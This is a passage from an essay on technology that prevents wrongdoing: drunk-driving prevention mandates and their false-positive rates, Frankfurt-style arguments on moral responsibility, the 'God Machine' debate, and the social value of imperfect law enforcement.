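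NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) told Congress in February that error rates near the legal alcohol limit were still "unacceptably high" and that no production car could passively measure whether a driver was over the limit. Cameras that watch the driver's eyes and face are further along, but most detect drowsiness or inattention, which NHTSA has found hard to tell apart from drunkenness. In June the agency invited comments on a planned simulator study with 48 drivers, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026). NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule by late October, according to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026).

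The House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 in January against removing the mandate's funding, but La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado* reports that a House committee approved an amendment in June to delay the mandate and strengthen privacy protections. The law contains no power to turn off a car remotely, though opponents often call the technology a government "kill switch". Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, makes a better objection in The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. He warns that the dashboard itself could become "your judge, your jury, and your executioner", and imagines a mother whose car shuts down after she swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet. Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost five relatives in 2019 to a driver almost four times over the alcohol limit, supports the mandate and believes each year of delay means more deaths.

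### How many blocks would be mistakes

The strength of Massie's objection depends partly on how often a device would block sober drivers. Suppose that drivers make 100 million trips and are drunk on 0.5% of them, and that the device blocks 99% of the drunk trips and 0.1% of the sober ones. It would block 495,000 drunk trips and, because sober trips are much more common, 99,500 sober ones. About one in six of the blocked trips would be sober.

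The device makes the same proportion of mistakes wherever it operates, but the chance that a particular block is a mistake depends heavily on how many drivers are drunk:

| Share of trips with a drunk driver | Drunk drivers stopped | Sober drivers stopped | Share of blocks that are machine errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 2,178,000 | 97,800 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 495,000 | 99,500 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 99,000 | 99,900 | 50% |
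| 0.06% | 59,400 | 99,940 | 63% |

The top row uses a figure from a 2007 roadside survey that Rich cites, in which 2.2% of American drivers on weekend nights were over the limit. The bottom row is closer to the average for all driving. NHTSA cites estimates of 127 million drunk-driving episodes in 2020 and 227 billion driving trips a year, or about 0.06% of trips. The episode estimate relies on self-reports, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, a device that judged almost every driver correctly on a Saturday night could be wrong most of the times it blocked someone on a Tuesday morning, when fewer drivers are drunk.

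If a system wrongly blocked sober drivers on 0.1% of the 227 billion trips made each year, it would cause about 227 million wrongful blocks a year. NHTSA's estimate for a system that is 99.9% accurate is lower, at "millions to tens of millions" of errors, but the agency does not show its calculation. Carmakers told regulators that even one false alarm in 10,000 trips could affect thousands of sober drivers a day. At 227 billion trips a year, that rate would produce about 62,000 false alarms a day.

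Letting a sober driver try again would easily correct some of these errors. If the two readings were independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row would be one in a million. But a broken sensor will probably give the same wrong reading twice, and a second try also gives drunk drivers another chance to pass.

Rich separates wrongly blocked drivers into people just under the limit, whom a slightly inaccurate sensor may misclassify, and people who have drunk nothing but whose device has malfunctioned. He would set the threshold a little below the legal limit, so that the sensor's inaccuracy mostly affects drivers who have been drinking and are already somewhat dangerous. This reverses the usual principle that it is better to free ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. Rich accepts the reversal because a blocked driver is not convicted or imprisoned. That is a reasonable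 answer for someone who has had three glasses of wine, but it does little for a sober nurse who cannot get to work and needs a more reliable machine.

### When the device is right and the block is wrong

In another of Rich's examples, a man is over the alcohol limit, his wife is in labour, and nobody else can drive her to hospital. Better sensors would not help, because the device already measures his blood alcohol and applies the rule correctly. Blocking the car may still do more harm than letting him drive.

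His defence would be necessity, which is hard to code because little of it concerns the car. A court would ask how great the danger was, whether an ambulance could have come in time, whether a neighbour was sober, and whether the risk to other people on the road was worth taking. Much of this concerns what could have happened instead. The answers can also differ between cases that a sensor would record identically. The Düsseldorf court, for example, accepted the defence in principle but refused it to the doctor.

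Programmers could list some emergencies in advance, such as childbirth or a wildfire, but they will not foresee all of them. The necessity defense exists largely for situations that legislators did not foresee either. Much simpler devices are also inflexible. The online magazine Cato Unbound points out that speed bumps enforce a limit well but may cause deaths by delaying ambulances.

An emergency button avoids the need for a list of exceptions, but it relies on the word of the person who presses it. Rich was wary of letting drivers bypass the alcohol device while it alerted the police, because drunk people are poor judges of whether their trip is necessary and the police would have to investigate each use. He also thought a device without exceptions might persuade people who could be needed to drive, such as men with heavily pregnant wives, to stay sober.

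His caution about alcohol looks justified if the bypass is at all easy to abuse. If one in 10,000 of the 127 million drunk trips were a real emergency, which is only a guess, a bypass would help nearly 13,000 drivers a year. If one drunk driver in ten pressed the button without good reason, it would also allow 12.7 million drunk trips. The case for a bypass is much stronger with a speed limiter, because its users are usually sober and the law can ration its use, as Washington State does.

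## Whether people remain responsible when they could not have done wrong

The obvious reason to deny credit to a driver whose car cannot speed is that he had no choice. This relies on the philosophical principle of alternate possibilities, the claim that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. People are responsible in this sense if they can fairly be praised or blamed for the act.

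Ordinary excuses seem to support the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals another man's lunch. People would normally blame him, but not if a bully or a neurological disorder had compelled him to do it.

There is also a more formal argument that people are to blame only if they could have acted otherwise. If Kristin is to blame for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so she must have been able not to rob it. The argument doesn't extend to praise. If Kristin doesn't rob the bank, she has done what she ought to do, but that doesn't show she could have robbed it. Devices that prevent wrongdoing mostly raise questions about praise, so this argument gives their critics little support.

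### A mechanism that never has to act

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In one of his examples, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only out of fear, he is not responsible for the act. If he acts for his original reasons, he is as responsible as he would have been without the threat, even though he would have given in to it if he had decided differently. Frankfurt concluded that coercion excuses people only when it explains what they did.

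A critic could reply that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore described a case in which Jones has no such alternative. A man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but prefers not to reveal this. He watches Jones and will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Black could then use hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to guarantee the result. Jones decides for his own reasons to do it, so Black does nothing.

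The American philosopher John Martin Fischer later made the case more concrete. In his version, Black is a neurosurgeon who has secretly put a device in Jones's brain and connected it to a computer. If Jones shows an inclination to vote for the Democrat, the computer will make him decide to vote for the Republican. Jones votes for the Republican on his own, so the computer never intervenes. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems as responsible for his vote as a man with no device in his head.

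Frankfurt argued that removing Black from the story would not change what Jones did or why he did it. If a fact does nothing to explain an act, it is no reason to excuse the person who did it. Frankfurt thought people accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse because they assume the speaker acted for that reason and didn't really want to do it. He proposed replacing the old principle with a narrower one, under which people are not responsible for an act if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise.

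### Whether Jones really had no alternative

Defenders of the original principle have looked for an alternative that Black left open. Jones could not have avoided voting for the Republican, but he could have avoided doing it on his own, since Black's computer would have produced the vote if he had leaned the other way. Fischer called such options "flickers of freedom" and thought them too slight to matter. If the computer had taken over, Jones would not have been doing anything, and it is hard to see how that possibility could make him responsible for a vote he cast himself. Some defenders answer that the alternative doesn't have to be something Jones does, and that it may matter only because it shows that nothing had settled his vote in advance.

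A more serious objection concerns how Black knows when to step in. He needs some sign of what Jones will decide, and Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch before one decision and never before the other. If the sign guarantees the decision, something fixed what Jones would do before he decided, and people who think that determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still change course after Black has decided not to step in, so he had an alternative. Frankfurt needs a case in which Jones is clearly responsible and has no alternative, and neither possibility provides one.

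Several philosophers have built new examples to escape this objection. In Derk Pereboom's, Joe is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him first, which could happen at any moment but might not change his mind. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make Joe cheat if such a reason occurs to him. None does, and Joe cheats. Nothing determined his decision in advance, but he could not have decided against cheating without first having the thought that would set off the device.

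In *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998), Mele and Robb describe a case in which Black needs no sign of what Jones will decide. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes the same decision himself at that moment. Critics reply that if every other decision is blocked in Jones's brain, his decision looks much like a determined one.

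Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and even those who think responsibility is compatible with determinism disagree about it. Like Frankfurt, Kadri Vihvelin holds that view, but she argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's stories should not change anyone's mind.

Much of the argument doesn't affect speed limiters, though. If determinism makes Jones blameless, it makes everyone blameless, including drivers in ordinary cars. A critic of limiters needs to show that the device itself takes responsibility away. In answer to the objection about signs, Fischer argues that even if Jones is not responsible, an idle device that has had no effect on him cannot be the reason. This claim is more modest than Frankfurt's and much harder to deny.

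### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined giving everyone a mechanism like Black's. Their God Machine is a computer that monitors all human thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit a grave wrong such as murder, torture or rape, and it then changes the person's mind or makes them forget the idea. It ignores petty theft, because Savulescu and Persson think interference with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse. They don't expect anyone to build the machine, but they want to know whether there is a good reason for most people's horror at it.

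Persson and Savulescu argued that a few people could soon kill millions, and that any safe and effective treatment to make people more moral should therefore be compulsory. Their main opponent was John Harris, a British bioethicist who supports many other kinds of human enhancement. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), Harris objected that compulsory treatment would take away the "freedom to fall", a phrase he took from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man able to stand but free to fall. Harris argued that without this freedom people cannot choose the good, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must."

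Frankfurt's case challenges the claim that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) describe someone who does the right thing after weighing the reasons, while a "freaky mechanism" in his brain stands ready to make him decide rightly if he starts to go wrong. The mechanism is never triggered. He could not have done anything else, but that is not why he does right, and they see no reason to praise him less.

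Harris compared a person who could not have done wrong to someone in a room who does not know that the door is locked. The comparison comes from the philosopher John Locke, who in 1689 imagined a man carried in his sleep into a locked room with someone he longs to talk to. The man wakes up and is glad to stay. Harris pointed out that he is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but they say that he still stays freely, because he thinks about it exactly as he would if the door were open. They also imagine a man who has no idea whether the door is locked and doesn't check, though he could, because he wants to stay. They argue that it would be odd if whether he stays freely depended on a lock that he freely chose not to test.

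Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answered with examples in which people lose something they never try to use. A government cancels someone's passport without telling him, and he never travels or finds out. Seriously ill people hoard painkillers in case they want to end their lives, the machine replaces the pills with sugar, and the patients die without trying to take them. Or the machine erases Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps, and he never needs it again. Harris thinks that in each case the machine or the government has harmed the person.

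Harris's examples show that people have lost freedom, but they don't show that anyone has lost responsibility. A man whose passport has been cancelled has lost the freedom to travel, but if he stays at home because he likes it there, staying is still his own doing. Harris's view and Persson and Savulescu's view can both be right, because Harris is mostly talking about which options people have, while Persson and Savulescu are mostly talking about whether people act freely when they take the option they want.

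According to Sparrow's *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Savulescu and Persson argued in 2012 that a machine preventing the gravest wrongs would not infringe the freedom of people who chose to act morally. By 2016 they acknowledged that the machine goes further than the law, because it removes the ability to commit those wrongs as well as the freedom to do so. In a further reply, *Enharrisment* (2016), they accepted that the machine undermines freedom and denied that it is a moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives.

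### Whether preventing victims is worth the loss

Persson and Savulescu's defence of the machine now depends on the harm it would prevent. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the literature, quotes their view that any loss "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims". Harris had said that he did not think everyone would be better off if evil were absent. In 2016 Persson and Savulescu cited Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes parents systematically abusing their small daughter and asks why such cruelty must exist just so that people can know good and evil. They doubted that Harris could make his claim with such assurance about the torture of a child.

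In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) thinks a more careful account of the freedom to fall might escape the God Machine argument. But he adds that defenders of that freedom would still have to explain why it is worth more than having people behave well. This is hard to do for options such as torturing a child, which nobody has much interest in keeping.

The defence gets weaker as the wrongs get smaller. Persson and Savulescu accept this, since their machine lets people steal and cheat on their taxes. By the same standard, the case for a speed limiter depends on how many deaths it prevents.

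### Who could overrule the machine

Harris also asked how anyone could regulate, challenge or review the God Machine, as people can with the authorities in a liberal democracy. Persson and Savulescu replied that an elected assembly could review it regularly. The assembly would decide about borderline acts and would have a stronger case for banning one if people began to commit it often. But some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people who have not consented, would stay permanently on a black list, and others on a white list. The machine would stop members of the assembly from moving an act off either list. Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy, but they point out that democracies make mistakes, citing Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

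Their answer has a serious flaw, because the assembly is supposed to check the machine, but the machine also controls the assembly on the questions that matter most. Somebody would have to write the permanent lists and decide what counts as "killing innocent people." That might include a doctor withdrawing treatment, or a pilot bombing a weapons factory with its workers inside. If the lists were wrong about such a case, no later assembly could correct them. Its members might not even know that they had wanted to, since the machine works unnoticed.

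The proposal does even less for an individual. The assembly would review kinds of act, and nobody would review what the machine did to a particular person. The machine might mistake a woman's decision to defend herself against an attacker for a decision to murder him, and change her mind. If she survived, she would have grounds for a complaint but wouldn't know it. She could contest the mistake only if the machine left her some sign that it had intervened.

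Sparrow, writing before Persson and Savulescu proposed the assembly, objects to the power the machine would give whoever runs it. He thinks freedom depends on people's relations with each other as well as on their options. He borrows Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but he is not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Even if the God Machine only stops murderers, the same techniques could change anybody's motives about anything. Sparrow concludes that people under the machine would lose their freedom altogether, including those whose motives it never changed.

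Sparrow also contrasts the machine with moral education. Parents and teachers shape children's values, but they should be able to justify those values if asked, and children may one day argue back and change the adults' minds. Someone who alters another person's brain doesn't have to give reasons. Sparrow also doubts that people too flawed to manage without such a technology could be trusted to run it, and a society with institutions good enough to control it would probably not need it.

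Sparrow goes too far when he says that people would lose all their freedom. Voters who could really limit the machine to preventing murder, and switch it off, would be much better off than Pettit's slave, who depends entirely on his master's good will. But Persson and Savulescu's voters can't do that, because they can't change the permanent lists.

His argument is weaker against a speed limiter, which can only hold down a car's speed. It would be stronger if an authority could secretly change the limiter's settings remotely.

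### From Frankfurt's mechanism to a car that will not start

Unlike Black's device, which is secret and works on decisions, a real alcohol sensor is public knowledge and works on the car. To see how much these differences matter, suppose a man has drunk too much at a party and has left his car outside.

In the version closest to Frankfurt's, the car has an alcohol lock that the man knows nothing about and that never has to stop him. He walks home because he is afraid of hurting someone, and he deserves full credit for deciding to walk. We can reach this conclusion without Frankfurt's argument, because the lock controls only the car and the man could have decided to drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about Locke's prisoner, who could not have left the room but could have decided to try.

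It is less clear whether the man at the party also deserves credit for not driving drunk, since the lock would have stopped him anyway. The encyclopedia gives the example of Bob, who sees a robbery and can't be bothered to call the police. Unknown to him, every phone in the city is dead. Bob is to blame for not trying to call, but he doesn't seem to be to blame for not calling, because no call would have gone through. Fischer and Mark Ravizza once argued from such cases that people must have had an alternative to be responsible for what they fail to do, though not for what they do. They later withdrew the claim. The question makes little difference to the man at the party, because people would admire him for his decision. If he left the car only because he saw a police officer, he deserves no credit, with or without the lock.

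If the lock is replaced with something like the God Machine, the machine makes the man decide to walk when he would otherwise have driven. He may feel pleased with himself, but he deserves no praise. Under Frankfurt's replacement principle, he is not responsible for deciding to walk, since he did so only because he could not have done otherwise. Whether he deserves blame depends on when the machine intervened. If it intervened after he had decided to drive, he did make a bad decision, though he may not remember it. If it intervened earlier, he made no such decision and can be blamed only for the recklessness that was leading him towards it.

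If a machine could prevent wrongdoing by changing people's intentions without their noticing, a man who walked home instead of doing wrong could not tell whether the machine had made him do it, and neither could anyone watching. This is a problem even for people the machine never affects. Persson and Savulescu say they would deserve credit for their restraint, but if they knew about the machine, they could never be sure that the restraint was their own. Frankfurt tells his readers that Black did not intervene, but people living with the machine would have no one to tell them whether it had.

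A car that will not start for a drunk driver prevents him from driving but not from deciding to drive. He is to blame for deciding to drive and for trying. His decision was as bad as a drunk driver's in an ordinary car. He is not to blame for driving drunk, since he didn't, but he deserves no credit for that either. Sparrow notes that a sedative gas might stop someone from completing an assault, and hardly anyone would think it had made the attacker more moral. The driver must still decide whether to give up and walk or look for another car.

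A device that stops a car from starting can also excuse the driver. If a man's wife is in labour and the device won't let his car start, he is not to blame for failing to drive her to hospital, just as he would not be to blame for failing to get through on a dead phone. He would be to blame if he didn't then call an ambulance. A sober nurse has the same excuse for missing work if the device's sensor is faulty, and the people who built or required the device would have to answer for the delay.

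Most real devices also differ from Frankfurt's in that drivers know about them. Someone who knows that his car won't start after three drinks may leave it outside because he doesn't want to hurt anyone, or only because it won't start. In principle, he deserves credit only in the first case. His position is similar to that of Jones under threat, who had already decided to do what the threat demanded. Frankfurt admitted that it would be very hard for anyone to know what had moved Jones. The driver may not know his own reason either, because he never had to choose.

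Persson and Savulescu reply that the man in the locked room stays freely because he thinks about leaving just as he would if the door were open. This reply doesn't cover a driver who knows about the ignition lock, because he doesn't think about driving home as he would without the lock, and may not think about it at all.

A device that everybody knows about also gives people new choices to answer for. A man whose car has an alcohol ignition lock is to blame if he disables it, or if he gets a sober friend to start the car and then drives drunk. He may deserve credit for fitting the lock. Sparrow, a strong critic of the God Machine, accepts that people may restrain their own later selves, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens.

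Defenders of the principle of alternate possibilities can agree, because most of them accept that responsibility can come from an earlier choice. They would blame Tom, who gets violent when drunk and can't stop himself from hitting someone, because he chose to drink. Similarly, a drinker who fits an alcohol lock to his own car deserves some credit every time it keeps him off the road. If a court ordered the lock, he doesn't get that credit, though he may deserve some for not tampering with it when he could have.

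## What people and legal systems learn from rule-breaking

An alcohol lock that stops a man from driving one night does not make him a worse person, but some critics worry about how years of living with such devices would affect people. They think people keep their moral judgement by using it, and would gradually lose it if machines stopped them whenever they were about to do wrong. Others worry about the law, because legislators and judges sometimes do not discover that a rule is bad until people break it.

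### Moral judgement and practice

The Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr (2010) argued in *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue* that a society that used digital locks everywhere could undermine the cultivation of moral virtue. Digital locks are software that controls what people can do with a file or a machine. Kerr's examples included a shopping trolley that won't go past the edge of the shop's land and a golf cart that cuts out when someone drives it towards the green. A golfer in Kerr's cart can drive wherever it lets him, without having to think about the grass and the people playing behind him as he would in an ordinary cart.

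The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2010), in *Inducing Moral Deliberation*, defends vague legal standards against precise rules, partly because judgement might need practice. Contract law, for example, requires people to act in good faith but doesn't list what that involves. Someone who wants to comply has to ask whether a deal is exploitative or merely shrewd, and what the other side would object to if they knew about it. Shiffrin compares moral agency to muscle, which people keep only by exercising it. She also thinks people owe each other this kind of attention, because respecting someone often means thinking about their needs.

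Guenther extends the point from vague laws to devices. He argues that people hold each other responsible because they credit each other with the ability to understand a rule and make themselves follow it. Citizens can also demand that legislators justify a rule, and judges can demand that an offender answer for breaking it. If devices ensured all compliance, nobody would need these abilities, and the institution of responsibility could become superfluous. People might then lose the ability to criticise the laws themselves. Guenther treats the danger as one of degree and doesn't conclude that governments should reject every device. He finds it hard to object to a chip that holds a car to the speed limit or detects a drunk driver.

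Guenther cites Shiffrin in support, but her argument is narrower than his. The practice she values comes from having to work out what is right, which is different from being able to do wrong. A driver who keeps to 50 km/h because the sign says so isn't working out what is right, with or without a speed limiter. Shiffrin herself says that traffic standards make people drive more safely but don't deepen their moral character.

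The alcohol limit fits Guenther's argument better. It is a precise number, but as Shiffrin points out, drivers can't sense their own blood alcohol, so they have to ask whether they have waited long enough or are safe to drive. With an alcohol lock, they no longer have to ask. Yet Shiffrin would not leave every question to people's judgement. She prefers a fixed age of consent to a vague test of maturity, because sexual desire distorts judgement when people need it. Alcohol also distorts the judgement of someone deciding whether he is fit to drive.

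Shiffrin's evidence that uncertainty makes people think comes mainly from roads. Engineers in the European "Shared Space" movement removed signs, markings and speed humps from villages, and drivers slowed down and their accidents were less severe. A speed limiter wouldn't stop drivers from thinking, since a driver held to 30 km/h still has to look out for pedestrians and decide who goes first.

The possibility of a serious mistake doesn't always make people think. Shiffrin teaches her students about a Missouri rule that kept permanently unconscious patients on life support unless there was clear evidence that they would have refused it. Many students are shocked by the rule, but although she hands out living-will forms, the share of the class that has filled one in is no higher by the end of term. In *Calculating the Standard Error*, Sheppard reviewed the empirical research and advised her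 to scale back her claim about standards. He also argued that a precise rule can provoke more thought than a vague one when it conflicts with something else people believe they ought to do. For example, a man driving his wife to hospital knows the speed limit but has to decide whether obeying it matters more than getting her there quickly.

### A community of people who choose

The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword is concerned more with the kind of society people live in than with individual skill. In *Human dignity, biolaw, and the basis of moral community*, he describes a moral community as one where people try to do the right thing and accept responsibility for what they freely choose. On this view, a society with no crime would still not be a moral community if nobody in it had chosen to behave well.

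Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, discusses the novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which doctors condition a violent young man called Alex so that he can no longer choose violence. The prison chaplain objects that the treatment takes away Alex's capacity for moral choice. Brownsword broadly sides with the chaplain, but he doesn't think this settles what governments may do. He calls it "ultra-provocative" to claim that choosing wrong is better than being conditioned to do right. That claim would put the chance to lead an authentic moral life above the interest in having any life at all, which Alex's victims stand to lose.

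The God Machine would do much the same to everyone, but a moral community can presumably survive some devices that leave people's motives alone, such as a limiter or a lock. *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling* defends a similar ideal of community, based on respect for the conditions that make human action possible. It concludes that governments should not categorically reject technological crime control, though it may challenge such a community.

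Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, asks what happens to human agency as governments rely less on law and more on technology. He thinks agency can be measured and that the total amount of it would fall. That may well be true, but the total includes choices that few people value, such as whether to drive home after six drinks. The worry is more serious if devices spread to the decisions Shiffrin describes, for instance if contract-negotiating software blocked every unfair term before either party had thought about fairness.

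### After the lock comes out

Alcohol interlocks allow a rough test of whether such devices weaken self-control. Courts order convicted drunk drivers to install one for a limited period, and the car will not start until the driver passes a breath test. Researchers can compare these drivers with similar offenders who had no interlock, both while the device is installed and after it is removed.

Suppose police re-arrest ten in every hundred offenders without a device in a year, and four in every hundred with one. If the rate for the second group settles at seven after the devices are removed, the drivers may have learned something. If it returns to ten, they have learned nothing from the device, but it has done no lasting damage. If it rises to thirteen, that would support Kerr and Guenther's argument.

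Even so, any of these results would be weak evidence about moral judgement. Arrests depend on what police notice, and a driver can stay off the road out of concern for others or fear of prison. Courts order interlocks for people who have already driven drunk, so these drivers may have less good judgement to lose. They also use only one lock, for a limited time, and are usually adults who learned to drive without one. Kerr worried about locks on everything, and Guenther about abilities that people might never develop. Testing these concerns would mean following people who had grown up with such devices.

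Punishing every offence may also weaken people's motives for obeying the law other than fear. W. Robert Thomas, an American legal scholar, argues that the state has a duty not to enforce its laws as fully as it can. One of his reasons is that constant threats may crowd out these better motives, making people readier to break the law whenever the threat lapses. He cites research in social psychology suggesting that voluntary compliance works better than forced obedience. He also thinks full enforcement insults citizens by treating them all as would-be criminals. Thomas concedes that the point about motives "rings a bit hollow" for murder, since hardly anyone refrains from murder only because of the police.

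### How breaking a rule can change it

Christina Mulligan, another American legal scholar, wrote *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (2008) when enforcement technology was still fairly crude. She discusses red-light cameras and the software that record companies used to search the web for illegal copies of songs. In a passage that Guenther quotes, she warns that if enforcement were perfect, campaigns against bad laws would struggle to build support.

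Laws against homosexuality are the usual example. *The Value of Breaking the Law* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an essay about Minnesota, which had a sodomy law until 2001 and legalised same-sex marriage in 2013. The essayist imagines that police had caught every offender since the 1850s, and asks how voters could then have come to accept relationships that nobody had ever seen. Thomas similarly argues that gay couples could live together, and their neighbours could get used to them, because states had largely stopped enforcing these laws. He thinks marijuana laws changed in a similar way, after many people had tried the drug and decided that it was less harmful than the law implied.

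Thomas distinguishes this quiet experimenting from civil disobedience, in which people break an unjust law publicly to draw attention to it. Civil disobedience doesn't depend on lenient police. Black students who sat down at whites-only lunch counters in the American South in 1960 expected arrest, and the arrests helped their cause. A door that opened only for white customers would have stopped them, while a camera that reported every sit-in would not. Calo makes the same point about Rosa Parks.

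Test cases work in much the same way. In 1998 police in Houston arrested two men under Texas's sodomy law. The men appealed their convictions, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court struck down the remaining sodomy laws. When a state rarely prosecutes, opponents of the law have few convictions to appeal.

The history of these laws therefore supports different conclusions about perfect enforcement and prevention. If police had detected and punished every violation, there would have been many more convictions to appeal against, but gay couples could not have lived quietly among their neighbors. As Rich feared, a device that made the conduct impossible would have left no convictions to appeal against, and it would also have prevented the couples' relationships. Mulligan's worry applies most strongly to such a device.

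One reader of Schneier's article objected that people could have tried a forbidden practice in another state or country. That is partly right, since the Netherlands allowed same-sex marriage in 2001 and voters elsewhere could see the results. But trying it elsewhere doesn't help if every country has the same bad law, as was nearly true of laws against homosexuality for long periods.

Another reader argued that lax enforcement protects bad laws. He thought many American speed limits were absurdly low and would soon go up if every speeding driver got a ticket. The legal essay *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* describes an imaginary technology called the Watcher, which reports the culprit in virtually every crime, and casts doubt on whether it would improve the law. The effect depends largely on who would be punished. Speeding drivers are probably a majority of voters in many places and could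 get a limit raised. Harsher enforcement against gay people in the 1950s would have fallen on a small minority whom most voters were content to see punished.

### A right to break the law

If violations are useful, courts could protect some of them deliberately. Fallon proposes this for the United States in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*. The Fourth Amendment limits searches, but under current doctrine it gives no protection against technology that detects only illegal things. The government could use such technology to find contraband in a bedroom drawer without opening the drawer or learning anything else about the owner. Fallon wants the amendment to leave room for a small amount of lawbreaking as well as protect innocent people from prying.

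The German legal scholar Timo Rademacher has explored a similar idea, which he calls a "right to violate the law". Older objections to surveillance, such as the exposure of innocent people's lives, carry less weight as machines get better at picking out only the guilty, so he looks for a different basis in constitutional law. One possible starting point is a 2018 decision on automatic number-plate checks, in which Germany's Constitutional Court held that people in a free society should generally be able to travel without having to account for their honesty.

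Custers prefers not to give citizens any such right, because rules would be pointless if people could choose which ones to obey. He would rather give officials a right not to enforce the law. They would enforce rules by default but could depart from them if they explained why, and technology could record the departures so that officials treated similar cases alike. Custers also cites Rademacher's suggestion that societies should decide deliberately which rules need unconditional compliance and which should never be perfectly enforced.

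Letting judges excuse particular cases of rule-breaking seems better than creating a general right to break the law. Such a right would have to cover the reckless driver as well as the conscientious protester, unless courts first decided who had a good reason. Judges already make that kind of decision when they consider a defence such as necessity, and they don't need a new right to do so.

### Whether laws evolve

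Custers's main argument is an analogy with biology. Members of a species differ in their DNA, partly because of random mutations. Most mutations are useless or harmful, but when conditions change, some may help animals survive and reproduce. A species with more genetic variation is therefore more likely to survive. Custers treats civil disobedience, patchy enforcement and judges' discretion as sources of mutation in a legal system, and public support as the equivalent of survival. Without variation, he argues, the law becomes rigid and out of date, people stop seeing it as fair, and it becomes expensive to enforce.

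Custers's analogy between rule-breaking and mutation is flawed because a mutation changes the DNA that offspring inherit, whereas a speeding driver doesn't change the speed limit. The law varies only when an official responds to the driver, for example when an officer lets him go or a judge makes an exception. In one of Custers's own examples, many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and a number of them later repealed them. He attributes the change to prosecutors giving such cases low priority, not to a campaign of blasphemy. His analogy is therefore mostly an argument for official discretion, which he also recommends.

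Public support is also a poor test of whether a rule is fair. Apartheid, which Custers discusses, survived for decades because the people who suffered under it had no vote. He accepts that evolution isn't the same as improvement and leaves it to lawmakers and judges to decide which departures from the rules are good. But once they are choosing, the process is no longer much like natural selection. Legislators can also get ideas without anyone breaking a rule, for example by copying another country or running a trial. Custers reports that Dutch laws are amended every five years on average, and presumably few of those amendments began with a violation.

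The analogy works better for software that learns from data. Custers points out that a system for issuing speeding fines could not learn to make an exception for justified drives to hospital if its data never included one. Even with such data, a person would still have to identify which drives were justified.

### Who gets away with it

A more practical objection is that imperfect enforcement does not give everyone the same room for mistakes. After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, the US Department of Justice found that local police had enforced jaywalking and similar rules far more heavily against Black residents. Thomas lists Jacksonville, Minneapolis and Seattle as other cities with the same problem. Nearly everyone jaywalks at some point, so a rarely enforced rule against it lets police stop almost anyone they choose.

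Unequal enforcement also complicates the history of reform. Thomas notes that attitudes to recreational drugs have changed most among white people with degrees, who could break drug laws with little fear of arrest. Courts convicted young Black men at disproportionate rates, although drug use varies little by race. Some people did learn from breaking drug laws, but others went to prison for it. States also used sodomy laws against gay people, although the laws often applied to everyone on paper.

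Thomas doubts that stricter enforcement would fix the problem. Police would probably find it easiest to catch the people they already catch. Senior managers can hide behind a company's structure, and wealthy defendants can afford to fight for years, while some innocent people plead guilty because they can't pay bail. His doubts are reasonable about policing in general but apply much less to speed cameras, which photograph expensive and cheap cars alike. Even so, a fixed fine hurts poorer drivers more, and a city can choose where to put its cameras.

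Lower fines can soften strict rules without leaving enforcement to luck. A driver who is caught once in every hundred times he speeds and fined £100 pays an average of £1 per offence. If cameras caught him every time, a £1 fine would cost him the same, and nobody would escape because of their neighbourhood or the colour of their skin. The legislature would have to lower the fine. Dutch authorities recorded 7.8 million traffic offences in 2020 even with incomplete detection, according to Custers, and catching every offence at the existing penalties would ruin many drivers.

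Legislators can also make the rule more lenient. Custers sees no harm in jaywalking in the middle of the night with nobody about, and notes that many places now switch off traffic lights at night where there is hardly any traffic. This gives every pedestrian the freedom that only those lucky enough not to be caught had before. It works when officials already know that the rule is too strict. If they don't, they may need people to break it first, and a small fine lets people do so without a heavy penalty.

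### Rules that gain nothing from being broken

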